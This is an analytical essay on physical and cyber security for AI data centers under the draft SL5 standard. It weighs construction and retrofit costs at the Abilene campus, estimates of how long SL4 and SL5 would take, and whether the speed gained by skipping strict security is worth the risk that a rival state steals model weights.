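The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on measures with long lead times, which it says "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". Several of them take up space. Each entrance to a protected area needs two interlocking doors with room for a person between them. Data traveling from there to another building needs hardened conduit with alarms. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. A guard on foot needs more than five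 minutes to cover a kilometer, so designers should choose the guard post's location when they lay out the roads.

Even cameras depend partly on early decisions. The Security Industry Association (2025) describes cameras mounted 18 feet up that owners expected to recognize faces, and license plate readers installed at angles that could never work. Builders also put cable outlets and equipment rooms in the wrong places, which leads to costly rework. The association blames the way design responsibility is divided, since fences and gates are usually part of the construction work while video and access control are not.

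TechRadar's *We're building the most critical infrastructure of our lifetimes*, an article by the chief executive of the security vendor Acre Security, calls physical protection the easiest thing to defer under deadline pressure and the hardest to add once the concrete is poured. This is true of walls and cable routes, but guards can easily be added later. An owner unsure which threats will come can keep many options open cheaply, for example by laying an empty conduit or leaving space for a second door.

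### Adding protection to a finished building

The delay from shielding a building would probably cost far less during construction than in a later retrofit. If retrofitting one building at Abilene took six months and its servers stood idle throughout, the idle time alone would cost about $390 million. If the same work added two months to construction, before the servers arrived, the idle building would cost about $8 million. Both durations are guesses, but the gap is so wide that better guesses would probably not close it.

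The owner could reduce the loss by closing one hall at a time. With four equal halls and the same six months of work, the idle time would cost about $98 million. But builders would work beside live servers for those six months, so the owner would again have to keep the two separate.

Secure government rooms are the closest comparison for the cost of the construction work itself. Their prices are only a partial guide, because those rooms are mostly offices, and a data hall has far more power cables and cooling pipes to seal where they pass through its walls. An agency can also move its staff to another floor for a few months, whereas few owners have a spare hall for 50,000 chips. A price per square foot from an office conversion is therefore best treated as a minimum. At an invented price of $500 per square foot, shielding all of Building 1 would cost about $240 million, which is less than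 the cost of leaving the building and its servers idle for four months.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that federal agencies assess the "retrofit potential" of existing government and commercial sites. This suggests that nobody had a reliable public answer then about whether such sites could be retrofitted. He also wants small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train them. If a model turned out after training to need stronger protection, its developer could move it to one of these facilities. Running the model there could be much cheaper than rebuilding the campus where it was trained, but the move would come too late to protect the training itself.

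Owners may also be forced to retrofit their buildings later. NIST's draft guidance is voluntary, but as Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST's security publications have been turning into regulatory expectations for more than a decade. Following the draft's basic measures while a building is still being designed is an inexpensive way to reduce the risk of a forced retrofit.

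### How hard builders are pushing

Crusoe set out to build Abilene at a record pace, and others in the industry describe similar pressure. In *Where Construction Meets Security*, David Fortune lists phrases he says are common at data center projects, including "Can we go faster?" and "I needed it yesterday." SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says* reports a similar view from an industry panel. These accounts show that people feel hurried, but not how often the hurry weakens protection.

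The Security Industry Association reports that some perimeter systems are not working when the data center goes live, so owners rely on temporary measures until the systems are fixed. It says other owners discover missing or wrongly installed parts only after the warranty has ended. The association's members benefit when owners worry about such failures, and poor coordination could cause them even without a rushed schedule.

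Abilene's schedule shows how large ordinary delays can be. If Crusoe's original targets, as Abdullahi reported them, meant the end of June 2025 for two buildings and the end of June 2026 for the rest, then by Epoch AI's dates six of the eight buildings were between ten weeks and six months late, a combined delay of about 657 days. At $2.1 million per building per day, that delay would have cost about $1.4 billion, or less if the servers also arrived late.

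None of this delay is publicly linked to security. It equals about 12 weeks for the whole campus, so a few extra days for testing locks and alarms would have been hard to notice. But security work adds to other delays, and a manager who is already three months late may be the least willing to add another week.

Security and speed still conflict after a building opens. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing and recovering from an intrusion. Shutting down all of Abilene for three days to search for an intruder would cost about $51 million, so an operator with only weak evidence of a break-in has a strong reason to leave the servers running. Operators can decide in advance who can order a shutdown, and on what evidence, without delaying construction.

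### Whether security fits inside other waits

Supporters of stronger security can argue that it need not delay anything, because developers are already waiting for power and equipment. The American Security Project cites an estimate that 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and calls power the biggest constraint on construction.

Politics can also stop a project. As Sofi explains, New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in 2026 to keep residents from paying for power lines those sites might never use. Planned data centers in the region served by the grid operator PJM would need 48.5 GW, roughly 30% of PJM's summer peak in 2025.

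Security work delays a campus's opening only if it finishes after everything else the campus needs. If a building takes 16 months to construct and shielding adds two more, the shielding causes no delay when the campus must wait at least 18 months for something else.

- If power arrives in month 20, the shielding delays nothing.
- If power arrives in month 17, the shielding delays the opening by one month.
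- If power arrives in month 14, the shielding delays the opening by the full two months.

Abilene's first two buildings use a 200 MW substation that dates from 2022, two years before crews cleared the land. The other six needed a larger substation. In satellite images, it looked nearly finished in January 2026, more than two months before Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete. The images can't show when the substation began supplying power, but they give no sign that finished buildings sat idle until it was ready. On-site gas plants further shorten any wait for power.

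Developers may not use even a long wait for security work. Sofi reports that they sometimes propose the same project to several utilities before choosing where to build, and few would pay for detailed security drawings for a site they may abandon. A better use of the time is work that isn't tied to one site, such as designing a standard hardened hall, negotiating security terms with the chip supplier and starting to vet the people who will need the most access.

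Security measures therefore usually add little time during planning but often delay construction. Choosing a safer layout, separate power controls or a better contractor takes little extra time if done while the project is already waiting. Shielding a hall takes time on site, which delays a campus whose power is ready.

Governments could also let companies with strong security build faster. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart suggested giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain security level. An owner who saved three months on permits could spend two of them on shielding and still open a month early. The exemptions would have to exclude safety and pollution rules, because waiving those would put neighbors and builders at risk.

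### How long SL4 and SL5 take

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that defined the security levels, says that measures against the most capable states could take "significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop and put in place. Most of its urgent recommendations were feasible within about a year if companies made them a priority. These include keeping copies of the weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access to them, and hiring outside experts to attack the system.

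SL4 falls between these two groups. RAND asks for isolated storage for the weights, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security. It warns that meeting SL4 may change how companies set up data centers. SL5 doubles the number of layers to eight. RAND recommends completing one level before paying for the next, but advises anyone in a hurry to start the slowest measures of the higher levels immediately.

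Later estimates differ mainly because they assume different amounts of help:

- Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario called AI 2027, estimated that a company could go from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months if the government treated the effort as a top priority. Most security professionals he polled at workshops thought SL5 would need that kind of help and take more than six months.
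- Thiergart said the work needed to happen in one to two years, which was a statement of what she thought necessary and not a forecast. Her task force now aims for 2028 or 2029.
- Nevo wrote in 2025 that the country was still "years away", and proposed a national effort lasting two to three years. Full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars.
- *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 essay by a member of the safety organization Apollo Research, put companies at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5. The author thinks changing how staff behave could take as long as building the technology.

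Progress so far supports the slower estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published in 2026, puts them at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. SL3 is supposed to stop attackers who come in through an insider's access, though using a model is different from copying its weights.

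These timelines fit poorly with campuses that take 16 months per building. When the first SL5 draft appeared in March 2026, all eight buildings at Abilene were finished or under construction. Abilene can reach SL5 only through retrofits, unless its designers already drew on the government's older rules for secure rooms. A building due in late 2028, such as the last one planned in Shackelford County, could still include the necessary walls and conduits from the start.

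### Whether a stolen lead was worth the speed

The case for speed rests on staying ahead of China. Critics answer that a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the model. In Dean's scenario, the leading American company is about six months ahead when China steals its best model in early 2027. The company moves to SL4 only after the theft.

A simple calculation shows when speed or security protects more of a lead. Suppose a company is *L* months ahead, strict security would cost it *s* months, and the chance of theft is *p* without that security and *q* with it. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, the expected lead is:

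Without strict security: *L* × (1 − *p*)

With strict security: (*L* − *s*) × (1 − *q*)

Suppose a company has a six-month lead that theft would erase. If a security program takes two months and leaves a 10% chance of theft, the company can expect to keep 3.6 months of its lead. Skipping the program preserves more of the lead only if the chance of theft without it is below 40%. The security professionals Dean polled strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, but people who attend security workshops may be more worried than most.

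Whether security is worthwhile depends heavily on how much time it takes. If it takes only a week, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft without it is above about 14%. Hardening one building while the others open on schedule could keep the delay close to a week. A theft might not erase the whole lead, because the thief still needs computers to run the model and the victim may soon have a better model. If a theft erased only half the lead, a two-month program would be worthwhile only above a 73% chance of theft.

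Defenders of speed also have a good point that strict security can slow research. The Apollo essay warns that researchers would wait for approval to run experiments, see fewer of one another's results and have less access to the newest models. The author fears this could slow safety research most, because much of it involves testing those models directly. Unlike a construction delay, which happens once, these restrictions would slow work every day.

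The SL5 draft tries to limit how much security slows research. It bans interactive coding only in the most protected area, where the weights are, and lets researchers test new code more freely elsewhere on the isolated network. But each protected area must fit inside a single facility, and large transfers between facilities must go on encrypted physical media. The draft concedes that training one model across distant sites may then be impossible. For a company that planned to link several campuses, that could be worse than opening one of them two months late.

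Rivals may also catch up without stealing anything. RAND reports that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival 16 months from now could match today's model with a quarter of the computing power. According to the Apollo essay, several groups will probably follow the first highly capable model within a year or so.

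Thiergart replies that security matters even more when rivals are close, because each then has a reason to sabotage the other. A company that loses several weeks just as AI begins to speed up AI research might never make up the lost time. Walls, guards and separate power controls help prevent sabotage even if the weights are no longer secret. Imperfect security also has value, as the Apollo essay argues, because a measure that stops criminals but not the best state hackers still reduces the number of people who can steal the model.

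A company that moves fast can also have its methods stolen or leaked, and a hardened campus does little to prevent that. Under Dean's definitions, a thief might need to remove 2 terabytes to steal a model's weights but only 1 kilobyte to steal an important idea. RAND warns that leaked methods could erode a technological lead. These methods are mostly in offices and in people's heads, so protecting them would rarely delay construction.

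Nevo points out that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if its competitors don't, and that it bears only part of the harm from a theft. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend public money for measures that no single company can justify commercially. If the same rules applied to every American developer, security would no longer put any of them behind the others, though they could all still fall behind foreign rivals.

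### How to find out

Construction schedules could largely show how much security work delays a building's opening. Builders already track which tasks cause delays, so an auditor could collect the records of 20 or 30 finished buildings and publish how many days security work added to each. Owners would have little reason to postpone that work if it typically added less than a week, but a typical delay of two months would make the case for hardening only a few buildings much stronger.

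On a campus with many similar buildings, the owner could also shield one building in a late phase, leave the next one unshielded, and compare their costs and opening dates. Converting one finished hall would then show what a retrofit costs. Lenders and regulators could use both results, and publishing them would not reveal guard routes or alarm settings.

To measure how much network isolation slows research, a developer could randomly assign similar projects to its normal network or an isolated one for three months, then count the experiments each group completed. If the isolated group completed 5% fewer, that would be a small loss in exchange for protecting a valuable model. If it completed half as many, the SL5 Task Force would need to redesign the rules before asking anyone to work under them.

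The chance of theft is the hardest number to learn, because a skilled thief leaves no trace. Dean counts a company as secure against a type of attacker if it would have a 95% chance of stopping an attempt of up to two months to steal its weights. Government teams with the skills of a foreign intelligence service could estimate the risk by making such attempts at several companies. If they usually succeeded, the risk would be high enough to justify even a two-month delay in many versions of the calculation above. If they usually failed against ordinary SL3 defenses, companies could keep building quickly and spend their security budgets on guards, testing and the few things they can't add later.
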